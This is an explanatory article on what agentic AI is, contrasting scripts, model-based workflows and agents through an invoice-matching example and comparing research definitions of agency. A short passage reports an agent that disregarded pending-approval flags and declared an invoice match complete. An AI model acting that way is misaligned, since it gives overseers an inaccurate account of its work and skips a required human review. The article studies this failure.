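# Agentic AI: how it is defined, and when more autonomy brings more benefit

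## From scripted automation to systems that pursue a goal

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, usually with incomplete information and limited human supervision. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agentic AI system handling a late delivery may search a company's records, write to the carrier, read the reply, change the order and continue until it has closed the case. Most agentic systems now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Software around the model turns some of the model's output into actions, such as querying a database or sending an e-mail.

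Computer scientists were already building software agents in the 1990s, but for a long time the agents in supply chains mostly followed hand-written decision rules and needed neatly structured data (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*). Language models let an agent work with ordinary e-mails and contracts, and respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The word "agentic" came into common use only in 2024.

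Businesses hope that such systems will lower costs and free staff from small decisions. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto on governing agents in organisations, lists these hopes alongside the risks that an agent may break compliance rules, disregard social norms or make decisions that are bad for the business. A system has more autonomy when it does more without human involvement. Whether more autonomy brings more benefit depends a good deal on how the system works and which cases it gets. The differences are easy to see in an ordinary office task, which a company can automate in at least four ways.

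### An invoice that does not match

A company orders 100 chairs at €50 each. The purchase order records what the company agreed to buy, the goods receipt records what the warehouse took in, and some days later the supplier's invoice arrives. Before paying, the accounts department compares the documents. *Blockchain Based Accounts Payable Platform for Goods Trade* (2021) gives the usual checks as inequalities:

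- Two-way match: invoiced quantity ≤ ordered quantity, and invoiced price ≤ ordered price.
- Three-way match: in addition, invoiced quantity ≤ delivered quantity.
- Four-way match: in addition, invoiced quantity ≤ accepted quantity.

The company owes the accepted quantity times the price on the order.

Now suppose the supplier ran out after 96 chairs and sent four of the successor model instead. The invoice lists 100 chairs at €50 each, for a total of €5,000. The warehouse has recorded 96 chairs under the article number on the order and four items under a number that isn't on the order. The three-way match fails because 100 is more than 96, and the formula yields only €4,800, so someone has to account for the other €200.

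Say the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 900 pass every check and 100 do not. The figures are illustrative, but a split like this is realistic. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) describes a "long tail of work", with 20% of case types typically accounting for 80% of cases. The other 20% of cases are spread over many rare types and take up much more of people's time than the common ones.

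### A fixed script

Robotic process automation (RPA) is one common way to process the 900 without people doing it by hand. The "robot" is a program that operates the screens of other software much as a clerk would. Van der Aalst and his co-authors call this working from the outside in, because the company leaves its accounting system unchanged and adds a program to operate it. The program applies if-then-else rules to structured data. RPA is a form of traditional automation, meaning software or machinery that carries out steps its designers fixed in advance.

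The invoice script reads the number fields of the three documents, and its designers have already chosen every step that follows. It either makes a payment or adds an entry to a queue of exceptions, which people work through by hand.

Every decision a program like this can make is written into it from the start. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) point out in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* that a situation without a predefined procedure may therefore force the system to halt or to depend on a person. The script works as designed when it puts the invoice for the chairs in the queue, but the company still needs a clerk to ring the warehouse, find out about the four substitutes and settle the matter.

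An unforeseen case is more dangerous when it looks regular. If the supplier starts to bill in dollars and the script compares only the numbers, every check passes and the company pays the wrong amount. Van der Aalst and colleagues warn that when the context changes, a robot can start making incorrect decisions without anyone noticing for some time.

### Workflows with a model inside

Some of the 100 exceptions are of kinds the clerks have seen before. Over the years they have labelled thousands of exceptions as price difference, short delivery, missing receipt or duplicate invoice. A classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples, can use that history to assign a new exception to one of these four classes. Code then starts the procedure for that class, such as requesting a credit note for a short delivery or sending the warehouse a reminder about a missing receipt. Allmendinger,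 Bonenberger and colleagues describe the same pattern for e-mail in *Multi-Agent AI*, where a model sorts the messages by content and RPA handles the remaining steps. The term for this pattern in the literature is "cognitive automation".

This is a workflow, a sequence of steps whose order someone has written in code, even if a model performs some of them. The invoice data go in, the classifier's label selects one of four branches that the designers wrote, and that branch produces a letter, a reminder or a payment.

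The classifier handles the chair invoice worse than the script did. The invoice has the numerical profile of a short delivery, so the classifier will probably label it as one, and the company will demand €200 back for chairs that are in its own warehouse. The script stopped when it had no rule, but a classifier of this sort always returns one of its labels, even when none fits, so the process continues, sometimes to the wrong action. The designers should send every case with a low probability score to a person, but this helps only if the odd cases get low scores, which nobody can guarantee.

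A language model can do more of the work inside the same kind of structure. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on automating business processes with language models, distinguishes between using a model in the data flow, which is what passes from one step to the next, and in the control flow, which is the order of the steps. Its "DataAgent" performs a single step, such as writing a report, from an instruction in plain language. Its "ControlAgent" chooses from a list of possible branches using a criterion in plain language. In the demonstration, a workflow read business lines from a spreadsheet, and the ControlAgent judged whether each line sold to consumers or to other businesses. Consumer lines led to a short chat message with the profit figure, while lines that sold to other businesses led to an e-mail with an analysis written by the DataAgent. The paper shows two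 runs of this one scenario, which is enough to establish that the design can work but not how often it fails.

Similar arrangements have since reached ordinary office software. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established RPA and workflow platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call a language model to draft replies, summarise messages or route them to the right staff member.

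In the chair example, the language model, unlike the classifier, can process the supplier's delivery note, a scanned page with the line "4 × successor model". Its summary of the case might well mention the substitution. But the workflow has no branch for substitute goods, so the model can only pick the least unsuitable branch or, if the designers provided one, the branch that leads to a person. Allmendinger and colleagues see the same limit in the ProAgent design, where the model can make decisions only at predefined points in the process.

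### The agent and its loop

In the remaining design, the company gives a language model the mismatched invoice, an instruction to settle the mismatch correctly, and a set of tools, but no sequence of steps. The model can search the order system and the mail archive, send messages to the warehouse and the supplier, correct a receipt, and release a payment up to some limit. It chooses each step after it has the result of the previous one. The output is either a settled invoice with a record of what the system did or a question to a member of staff.

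*Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang that the AI company Anthropic first published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. This is one of many competing definitions of "agent". It depends on whether the order of the steps is set before the system receives a case, not on how much AI the system uses. A workflow may call the most capable language model available at every step and still be a workflow.

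Calvanese and colleagues similarly distinguish automation, which executes tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy, which lets an agent choose how to act within a "frame" of constraints. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* that an organisation cannot fully control autonomous agents, so a description of the process must also contain each agent's goals. The organisation can then limit the strategies the agents may adopt.

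Companies are considering agents for this job. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a business agent for invoice exceptions, which either handles the exception itself or works with other agents to offer the user options based on earlier actions. It deals with missing receipts first. Another listed agent covers disputes with suppliers, including wrong unit prices and credit memos. The entries briefly describe what the agents are intended to do and give no figures on how well they do it.

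An agent works in a loop. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, divide it into perception, cognition, planning and execution, with the outcome of each action feeding back into the next round. For the chair invoice it might run like this:

1. **Observe.** The agent retrieves the three documents: 100 chairs on the order, 100 on the invoice, 96 on the receipt, and four items with an unfamiliar number.
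2. **Update.** Two explanations fit. Four chairs never arrived, or four chairs arrived under another number.
3. **Plan.** The delivery note would tell the two apart, and a search costs next to nothing.
4. **Act.** The agent searches the document archive for the order number.
5. **Observe again.** The search finds nothing.

An agent differs most from a script in the fifth step. An empty search result would end a script unless its designers had planned for that failure. The agent makes a new plan and searches by the supplier's name and the delivery date, finds the note and sees the line about the successor model. It then messages the department that ordered the chairs, which replies that the substitutes are fine. The agent corrects the receipt, repeats the match and releases €5,000. Donta and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that meets an unexpected obstacle. The system has to reconcile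 the failed movement with the goal and, if necessary, make a new plan.

In an agent built on a language model, the "picture of the situation" is largely a growing text record of the instruction, the tool results and the model's own notes, which the model processes again before each choice. Anthropic notes in its guide that the surrounding software can be simple, typically a language model that uses tools in a loop with a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. It also stresses that the agent needs "ground truth" at every step, meaning real results from the environment, because otherwise it cannot assess its progress.

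Real results do not help if the agent fails to use them. *TRACE* (2026) describes such a failure by an agent processing a consulting firm's invoice for $45,000. The agent followed a written procedure that treated amounts below $50,000 as standard. Nobody had updated the procedure to match the company's current policy, which required procurement review above $25,000. The vendor's record was flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order listed procurement approval as pending. Despite this evidence, the agent noted that the vendor had approved status and that the amounts agreed, and treated the match as complete.

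### From a goal to tasks

A computer cannot execute the goal "settle the mismatch correctly", so the agent has to break it down. Trumpler and colleagues separate this work into two parts. Goal decomposition turns the objective into a hierarchy of smaller goals and tasks, which determines what the agent should accomplish. Task formation generates the executable actions that achieve a given sub-goal. For the chairs, the sub-goals might be to establish what arrived, find out whether the company accepts it, make the records agree and pay the right amount. Task formation would then turn the first sub-goal into a search of the archive and, if that fails, a message to the warehouse.

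*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a fuller example, in which a system had to check a vendor's invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract with 15 line items for software licences, services and maintenance. A planner divided the task into eight actions. The early ones extracted the lines from the invoice and the rates from the contract. Others checked licences, hours, maintenance fees and tax, and the last two produced a report of discrepancies and a recommendation on approval. Five agents carried out each action and voted on the result. All five agreed on each of the first six actions. On the seventh, one agent added up a column wrongly, so the system raised the number of agents to nine, and eight of them agreed. The system found an overcharge of $234.18, which came from applying the wrong service tier.

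The system uses voting because errors accumulate over a chain of tasks. If each of eight steps is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and nobody catches them, all eight are right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The invoice example illustrates what a decomposition looks like, but it is a single success that the system's own developers picked as a case study, so it cannot show how far voting solves the problem.

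The list of eight actions looks much like a workflow, but a planner produced it for one invoice, whereas in traditional automation people design the sequence for all cases during development. An agent may also reorder or replace its tasks halfway through, as happened with the missing delivery note. Companies hand over more of this planning to some systems than to others, and Trumpler and colleagues treat this as one of the things that separate low from high autonomy. In their scheme, a human sets the overall goal at every level of autonomy.

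### Choosing an action under uncertainty

The agent seldom has all the facts when it must act. Decision theory has a standard rule for this situation, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility given what one has observed. Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. For an action *a* and observations *o*:

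EU(*a* | *o*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *o*) × Σᵣ P(*r* | *s*, *a*) × U(*r*)

Here *s* runs over the possible situations and *r* over the possible results. For each situation, the formula takes how good the action's results would be on average and weights that by how probable the situation is.

Suppose the agent has retrieved only the three documents and can either pay in full or pay for 96 chairs and claim a credit for four. Paying in full loses €200 if the four chairs never came. Claiming a credit loses, say, €60 in staff time and goodwill if they did. Based on past cases, the probability that the chairs are missing is 70%. Paying in full then has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−200) = −140, and claiming has 0.3 × (−60) = −18, so the agent should claim. After the agent finds the delivery note, the probability that the chairs are missing drops to perhaps 10%. Paying in full now scores −20 and claiming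 −54, so the agent should pay. The delivery note alone reversed the decision, since the tools, the two options and the company's interests stayed the same. The two options score the same when the probability that the chairs are missing is about 23%.

A language model generates its next action as text rather than by computing this sum, and in most systems nobody has entered a probability or a utility. The rule is still useful because it provides a standard for judging the system's choices, and because its three factors correspond to different gaps in knowledge.

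P(*s* | *o*) represents **uncertainty about the situation**, such as whether the chairs on an invoice have arrived. Donta and colleagues include "partially observable environments" in their definition of agentic AI, meaning that the system sees only part of what matters. The natural remedy is to observe more, which is often easy for an invoice.

**Uncertainty about the effects of actions** is represented by P(*r* | *s*, *a*). The agent may have the facts about the chairs right and still be unable to predict what will happen when it writes to the supplier. The claim may go to an inbox that nobody reads. Correcting the receipt may trigger an automatic reorder of four chairs. An agent can learn some of these effects by acting in small steps and checking each result, provided the steps are reversible, which a bank transfer often isn't.

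**Uncertainty about what the principal wants** is uncertainty about U(*r*). The calculation above assumes that the company is happy with the successor model. If the chairs are for a conference room where all of them must match, paying in full is wrong even though all the goods arrived. The word "correctly" also does not settle whether the company would rather lose €200 than quarrel with an important supplier. When several utility functions are plausible, the agent can in principle average them, weighted by probability. Searching the warehouse records again will not narrow them down, because the relevant information is in people's heads or in policies that may be out of date, like the $50,000 threshold in the *TRACE* case.

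*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, includes a task whose main difficulty is this last kind of uncertainty. A customer wants a system that reviews supplier invoices and flags those that a person should stop. The test withholds the decision rule and all examples of several types of fault, so the builder has to get the rule from the customer. The finished reviewer then faces 60 invoices. Correct flagging decisions count for 30% of the score and the share of faulty invoices caught for another 30%, with the rest split between naming the right type of fault and giving a usable reason. The separate credit for catching faults reflects a preference for false alarms over missed faults, which cost an accounts department more. A builder who didn't learn this could easily aim for the wrong balance between them.

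### What the company gains and gives up

The gain from using an agent is in the 100 exceptions. Writing a script for each rare type of case costs more than it saves, so van der Aalst and colleagues expected people to keep handling the rarest ones. An agent doesn't need a separate rule for substitute chairs, split deliveries or a supplier that has merged with another and changed its bank account. If it works, one system can handle many types of case that were each too rare to automate.

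In return, the company gives up knowing the path in advance. The four-way match has four yes-or-no checks, so a script built on it faces at most 16 combinations, and a tester can try them all in an afternoon. An agent with ten tools and up to twelve steps has about a trillion possible sequences of tool calls, not counting variations in its messages, so testers can only try a sample. The same invoice may also take a different path on a second run. Calvanese and colleagues see this as a technical risk in its own right, since the behaviour of systems that rely on language models is hard to test and debug.

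For the 900 routine invoices the trade looks poor, judging by a direct comparison in a different line of work. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a script and an agent for the same job, which was to download the breast-imaging reports of 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal. Both ran twice, a week apart:

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
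| Correct decisions to download or not | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

If the results for medical reports also held for invoices, which is only a guess, giving the 900 invoices to such an agent would produce about 22 more wrong decisions a month and take about 52 hours of machine time instead of 4.

The agent had little chance to show its strengths in this experiment. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the portal's layout did not change during the study, so the agent had nothing to adapt to. Their instructions also laid out the agent's steps in order, and fixed code did the filtering and captured the documents. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is small and well behind the best available in 2026. A better model would probably narrow the gap in accuracy, though perhaps not in cost. The study measures what is lost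 by using an agent for work that doesn't need one, and it fits the advice in Anthropic's guide to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. For the invoices, that means keeping the script for the 900 and trying the agent on the 100, where the agent can use the script for routine steps such as posting a payment.

The mistakes in the experiment are more informative than the averages. The script downloaded five documents it should not have. Schulz and colleagues used the logs to trace these errors to a fault in how the script chose between parts of the web page. They corrected the fault and saw no more errors from that cause. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions. The paper nonetheless reports that the agent achieved complete downloads for every registered patient,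 which is hard to reconcile with the five missed reports. Schulz and colleagues do not know why the two rounds differed and leave the question to future work.

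## How AI research defines agentic systems

Comparing a script with an agent requires being able to tell them apart. This is easy enough for the invoices, because people wrote the script's steps in advance and the agent picks its own, but a general definition has been much harder to find. In *Intelligent agents*, an early survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing a question for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for other AI researchers. They thought the lack of a definition might not matter while people were building useful systems, but feared that "agent" could become a "noise" term that people would apply to almost anything.

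### Definitions from the 1990s

Wooldridge and Jennings describe a weak notion of agency that they expected to cause little argument. In this sense an agent is a piece of hardware or, more often, software with four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability, meaning that it exchanges messages with other agents and possibly with people
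- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes
- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal and does more than respond

Some AI researchers used "agent" in a stronger sense, for systems they described or built using concepts that normally apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. This vocabulary fits almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings cite Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description adds nothing, because we already understand how a switch works. But when a system is too complicated to explain through its mechanism, describing its beliefs and goals may be the simplest way to predict what it will do. Whether something is an agent in this stronger sense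 therefore depends partly on how well the observer understands it, which would make the definition awkward to use in a contract or safety rule.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab put more weight on the environment. Also in 1995, she defined autonomous agents as computational systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment, and so achieve the goals their designers gave them. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, quote her definition along with nine others and try several of them on an ordinary payroll program. They could not tell whether Maes's definition excluded it, but the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook clearly did not. The textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If receiving input counts as perceiving and producing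 output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser distinguish an agent from a mere program by defining it as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A software agent's "own agenda" can be a goal that a designer built in. A payroll program is not an agent because its output does not normally change what it reads the next time, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. For the same reasons, a spell checker that someone runs on a finished document is usually not an agent, although one that corrects mistakes as a person types might be.

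### The thermostat problem

A thermostat satisfies every clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. When a thermostat set to 20 °C measures 18 °C, it turns on the heating, which warms the room and raises the next measurement. It is part of its environment, senses it, acts on it over time, pursues a goal that its designer built in, and changes what it will sense later. They accepted this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

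They also conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful, and suggested adding further properties to pick out smaller classes. They listed nine properties, four of which are required: every agent must respond to changes, control its own actions, pursue goals and run continuously. The other five are optional, including being "flexible", which they explain as having actions that are not scripted. Under their 1996 definition, a system could therefore be an agent without choosing its own steps, which is the property most people now mean when they call a system agentic.

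Franklin and Graesser's definition oddly counts an office thermostat as an agent but not a script that pays 900 invoices a month. The script could qualify with a small change, if it ran continuously, marked each invoice as paid and skipped the marked ones on its next pass. Its output would then affect its later input, and it would no longer stop after one run, so neither reason for excluding the payroll program would apply. Yet the script would make the same decisions as before. The definition distinguishes systems that run in a feedback loop from systems that don't, and a feedback loop can be entirely scripted.

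Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. That makes a broad definition reasonable for a textbook, which can use the same concept to explain a thermostat and a chess program, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know which of its systems need a different kind of testing. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat would qualify as an agent under the traditional definition, and that people who work with language models now use the word more narrowly.

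### Agency as a matter of degree

Many researchers grade systems by how agentic they are instead of sorting them into agents and non-agents. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) summarises one such account, by Chan and colleagues (2023), as distinguishing agency from ordinary software by four properties, each a matter of degree: people specify fewer of the operations, the system's behaviour is more goal-directed, people mediate less of what it does, and it plans over a longer term.

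In the same year Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI gave the scale a name. A system has more "agenticness" the better it can adapt and reach complex goals in complex surroundings while people supervise it only a little. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents and Agentic AI*, a review of agents for manufacturing, set out its four dimensions, which are easy to apply to the agent that settled the invoice for the chairs:

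- Goal complexity is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can accomplish, taking reliability, speed and safety into account. Settling a mismatch is harder than comparing three numbers.
- Environmental complexity covers the variety of settings, the number of parties involved and the length of time. The agent had to deal with a supplier, a warehouse and the department that ordered the chairs.
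- Adaptability is the ability to cope with something new, such as four chairs of a successor model.
- Independent execution is the ability to reach the goal with little human intervention.

The thermostat is not a problem for this scale, because its overall agenticness is close to nil. It needs no supervision for months, so it does well on independent execution, but its goal is trivial, its environment amounts to one temperature reading, and it can adapt to a broken window only by heating more. Running without supervision counts for little unless the system also achieves something difficult.

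The scale mixes agenticness with capability, or how well a system performs. Because goal complexity depends partly on reliability, an invoice agent that makes fewer mistakes after an update becomes more agentic, even if nobody gives it more freedom.

Kapoor and colleagues thought there were already enough definitions, so they collected the factors that make a system count as more agentic under existing ones. They found three clusters. The first concerns the environment and goals. A system is more agentic if its environment is complex and it pursues complex goals without being told how. The second concerns the user. A system is more agentic if the user can instruct it in plain language and supervises it less. The third concerns the design. A system is more agentic if it uses tools, makes plans or lets a language model determine the order of the steps.

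The design cluster describes how people built the system, while the other two describe what it does and for whom. Two invoice systems that behaved identically could get different grades because one was built around a language model and the other around a very large set of rules. This may be sensible in practice, since the model is likely to behave differently on the next unusual case, but it means that watching a system work is not always enough to grade it. There is also no rule for combining the clusters, so an agent that makes elaborate plans but asks a clerk about each step could rank above or below one that does a simple job unattended.

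A profile avoids the need to add anything up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science, published between 1995 and 2024, and extract four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity covers such things as the number of subgoals and the trade-offs between them, and generality is the range of tasks and fields in which the system works. Each property has a scale from 0 to 5, and four well-known systems get these grades:

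| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude with tools the same grade for autonomy, although AlphaGo can affect nothing but a game. They grade the car as the most autonomous of the four systems but less general than a chatbot. The properties therefore appear to vary separately in their grading. The grades are their own judgements and describe models that are now several generations old. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also call for better ways to measure the four properties.

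The efficacy scale in particular needs work. It combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment, and ranks physical environments above "mediated" ones, where a system affects the world only through people. A thermostat would score 3 on the paper's matrix because it has minor effects in a physical environment. That is higher than the score for ChatGPT-3.5 and equal to the score for Claude with tools. A bank transfer is hard to place because it moves no physical object and needs no human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a rough guide and suggest that it might also include reversibility and scale, which would help place the transfer.

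*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), the newest graded account, uses five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence means that a system stays logically consistent across its memory, context and intentions, and no other graded account lists it separately. An invoice agent would lack it if it accepted the successor chairs on Monday and sent the supplier a claim for four missing chairs on Tuesday. Lassiter and Bent define agenticness as the degree to which a system shows the characteristics people commonly associate with an agent. This definition is circular without the five dimensions, which specify those characteristics.

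Their main contribution is a collection of existing tests, arranged by dimension. One of the tests under environmental interaction is the Tool Dexterity Index, which AlShikh and colleagues proposed in 2025:

TDI = (sum of tool-use scores) / (number of opportunities to use a tool)

The index gives +1 for an optimal tool use, −1 for a misuse and −0.5 for overlooking a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that has ten opportunities, makes the best choice in seven, overlooks a better tool in two and misuses one gets (7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. A script that has only one tool and always uses it correctly would get a perfect 1. The index therefore measures how well a system uses the tools it has, which is closer to capability than to agenticness. Anyone judging how agentic a system is still has to decide how much weight to give a high score.

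### Plans that did not exist beforehand

Two recent definitions again separate agents from other systems, both by whether the system makes plans. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that companies use "agent" for everything from a system that answers one prompt to one that handles customer support in many steps. They propose defining AI agents as software systems "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". An environment is non-deterministic when the same action can have different results, as when one supplier answers a message and another ignores it.

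This definition excludes the thermostat, which makes no plans, but it is less clear whether it excludes chatbots. A chatbot that can write a good plan for settling the chair invoice is literally "capable of creating" a plan, even if it can't carry out a single step. Mitchell and colleagues probably don't intend to include such a chatbot, since they explain that recent agents divide a goal into subtasks and also execute them without direct human intervention. They describe this independence as common to recent agents but leave it out of the definition. They also think agents can be understood on a sliding scale, so the definition marks where the scale begins.

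Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that computer science needs a standard unit for the pursuit of goals. Existing units, such as the file, the transaction and the process, help people build and reason about systems. A process, for example, is a running program that the operating system can isolate, schedule and limit. Foster distinguishes it from an agent: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

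He lists four properties of agentic systems. They persist over time, decide for themselves when to act, pursue goals, and operate in open environments that nobody has fully described to them in advance. He then raises the obvious objection that much older software has some or all of these properties. A Kubernetes operator, for example, is a program that watches a cluster of servers and, much like a thermostat, corrects it whenever its actual state departs from the desired one. It runs for months and acts without prompting.

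Foster defines agentic systems by where their behaviour comes from. He uses "policy" to mean a mapping from observations to actions. The developer of a Kubernetes operator fixes its policy before deployment and the operator executes it, whereas an agent generates a course of action after it receives a goal. Foster describes a continuum that starts with a fixed procedure, moves to a policy with adjustable parameters and then to a planner, and ends with an open-ended generator of policies, which is the end he calls "agency".

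AI planners have also generated their own courses of action for decades. A program called Remote Agent did so aboard a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Foster distinguishes such planners from agents built on language models because engineers first had to give a planner a formal model of the possible states, the available actions and their effects, and the planner then searched within that model. An agent built on a language model has to work out while acting which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether a step can be undone. In the chair invoice example, nobody had told the agent that a line on a scanned delivery note could explain a mismatch in quantities.

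The resulting definition has four parts, written (*G*, *Π*, *M*, *E*):

- *G* is the goal, which may be incomplete or change over time. For the invoice agent it is to settle the mismatch correctly.
- *Π* is the policy generator, here the language model and the software that runs it in a loop.
- *M* is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour.
- *E* is the interface to the environment, meaning the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

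Foster offers this as a way to organise the concepts and leaves a rigorous formal model to later research. He applies it to a language model without memory, a Kubernetes operator, and a robot that follows a preset path, and concludes that none of them is an agent. He deliberately leaves authority out of the four parts because it belongs to the relationship between an agent and its principal. For example, the invoice agent may be able to release €5,000 without having permission to do so.

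Of these definitions, Foster's answers the thermostat problem most convincingly. It also explains why agents are harder to test. Testers can inspect a fixed policy before deployment, but with an agent they can inspect only the system that will generate policies. Foster's memory requirement is less convincing. An agent that starts from scratch with each invoice and keeps notes only while working on it may not have memory in Foster's sense, yet it plans and acts as freely as an agent that remembers last month's invoices.

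### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their products

Companies that sell agents have shorter definitions, two of which Lassiter and Bent quote. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows and requires that an agent's language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

OpenAI defines an agent by the result for the user, and Anthropic defines it by how the system gets there. The invoice script that pays 900 bills a month independently accomplishes a task for the company, so it meets OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's because it doesn't direct its own process. An agent that picks every step itself but needs a clerk's approval before each one does direct its own process, but one could hardly say that it works independently, as OpenAI requires. OpenAI's product definition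 is also much looser than the agenticness scale from its own researchers, since it doesn't require any level of complexity in the goal or environment.

Unclear definitions affect users in practice. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which what people expected an agent to do often did not match its behaviour. Some participants misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, a pattern Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling".

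### Four systems under seven definitions

The disagreements between the definitions are easier to see when each is applied to the same four systems. The thermostat and the payment script are the ones described above, with the script running once for each batch. The chatbot is a language model that answers messages, has no tools and keeps no memory between conversations. The coding agent receives a bug report, reads the relevant files, then edits the code and runs the tests until they pass. It also keeps notes on the project for next time.

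| Definition | Thermostat | Payment script | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Yes | Yes, if input counts as perceiving | Yes, on the same reading | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: acts over time and affects what it senses later | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues: degree of agenticness | Very low | Low | Medium | High |
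| Mitchell and colleagues: creates plans to suit the context | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Foster: generates its own policy, with memory | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's product definition: accomplishes tasks independently | Arguably | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic's product definition: model directs its own process and tools | No | No | No | Yes |

Franklin and Graesser classified the thermostat themselves, and Foster classified memoryless language models. The payment script entry applies Franklin and Graesser's classification of a payroll program. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions, and some are debatable.

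All seven definitions agree on the coding agent. They differ on the simpler systems, most sharply on the thermostat and the chatbot. Franklin and Graesser include the thermostat but probably not the chatbot, because they require that an agent not need anyone else to supply its input or interpret its output, and a chatbot relies on a person for both. The chatbot ranks well above the thermostat on the agenticness scale, since it can help with a great variety of difficult questions while the thermostat only compares two temperatures. The results differ because the older definition depends on how a system is connected to its environment, while the newer one depends mostly on the difficulty of what the system can do.

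Benthall and Clark would count even chatbots as agents in the classic sense. Developers train chatbots on users' approval and disapproval to produce the responses people like best. This amounts to maximising a reward, which is what rational agents do in the standard theory. The argument is correct within that theory, but Benthall and Clark also say that there are many trivial ways to fit the theory's central equation, so the argument mainly shows that the classic definition is loose.

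### "AI agent" and "agentic AI"

People often use "agent" and "agentic" interchangeably. Lassiter and Bent think this confuses a kind of system with a property that systems can have to different degrees. In their view, researchers first need clear criteria for what counts as an agent, and can then study agenticness as a set of measurable abilities.

Ren and colleagues think an agent becomes an agentic AI system when its autonomy, adaptability and ability to reason about goals reach "a sufficiently high threshold", but they don't say where that threshold is. They also describe agenticness as a spectrum and the arrival of agentic AI as a paradigm shift. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because any particular threshold on a spectrum is a matter of convention.

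Others see a difference in kind between AI agents and agentic AI. In *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) contrast "conventional AI agents constrained by predefined roles" with agentic AI, which they say combines insights from several disciplines and adapts its strategy. But they also describe agentic AI as an AI agent with language models, tools and knowledge-based systems added to it. An agent with added parts is presumably still an agent, so the difference seems to be one of equipment. In the simplest usage, which also follows most naturally from the OpenAI paper, an AI agent is a system that observes, chooses and acts in pursuit of a goal, and an agentic AI system is one that shows the properties of an agent to a high degree, however many agents it contains.

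Dividing a system into several agents doesn't by itself make it more goal-directed. Many products marketed as multi-agent systems split a job among several calls to a language model, each with its own instructions. Benthall and Clark compare this to splitting a program into subroutines. The division may improve performance or make the software easier to maintain.

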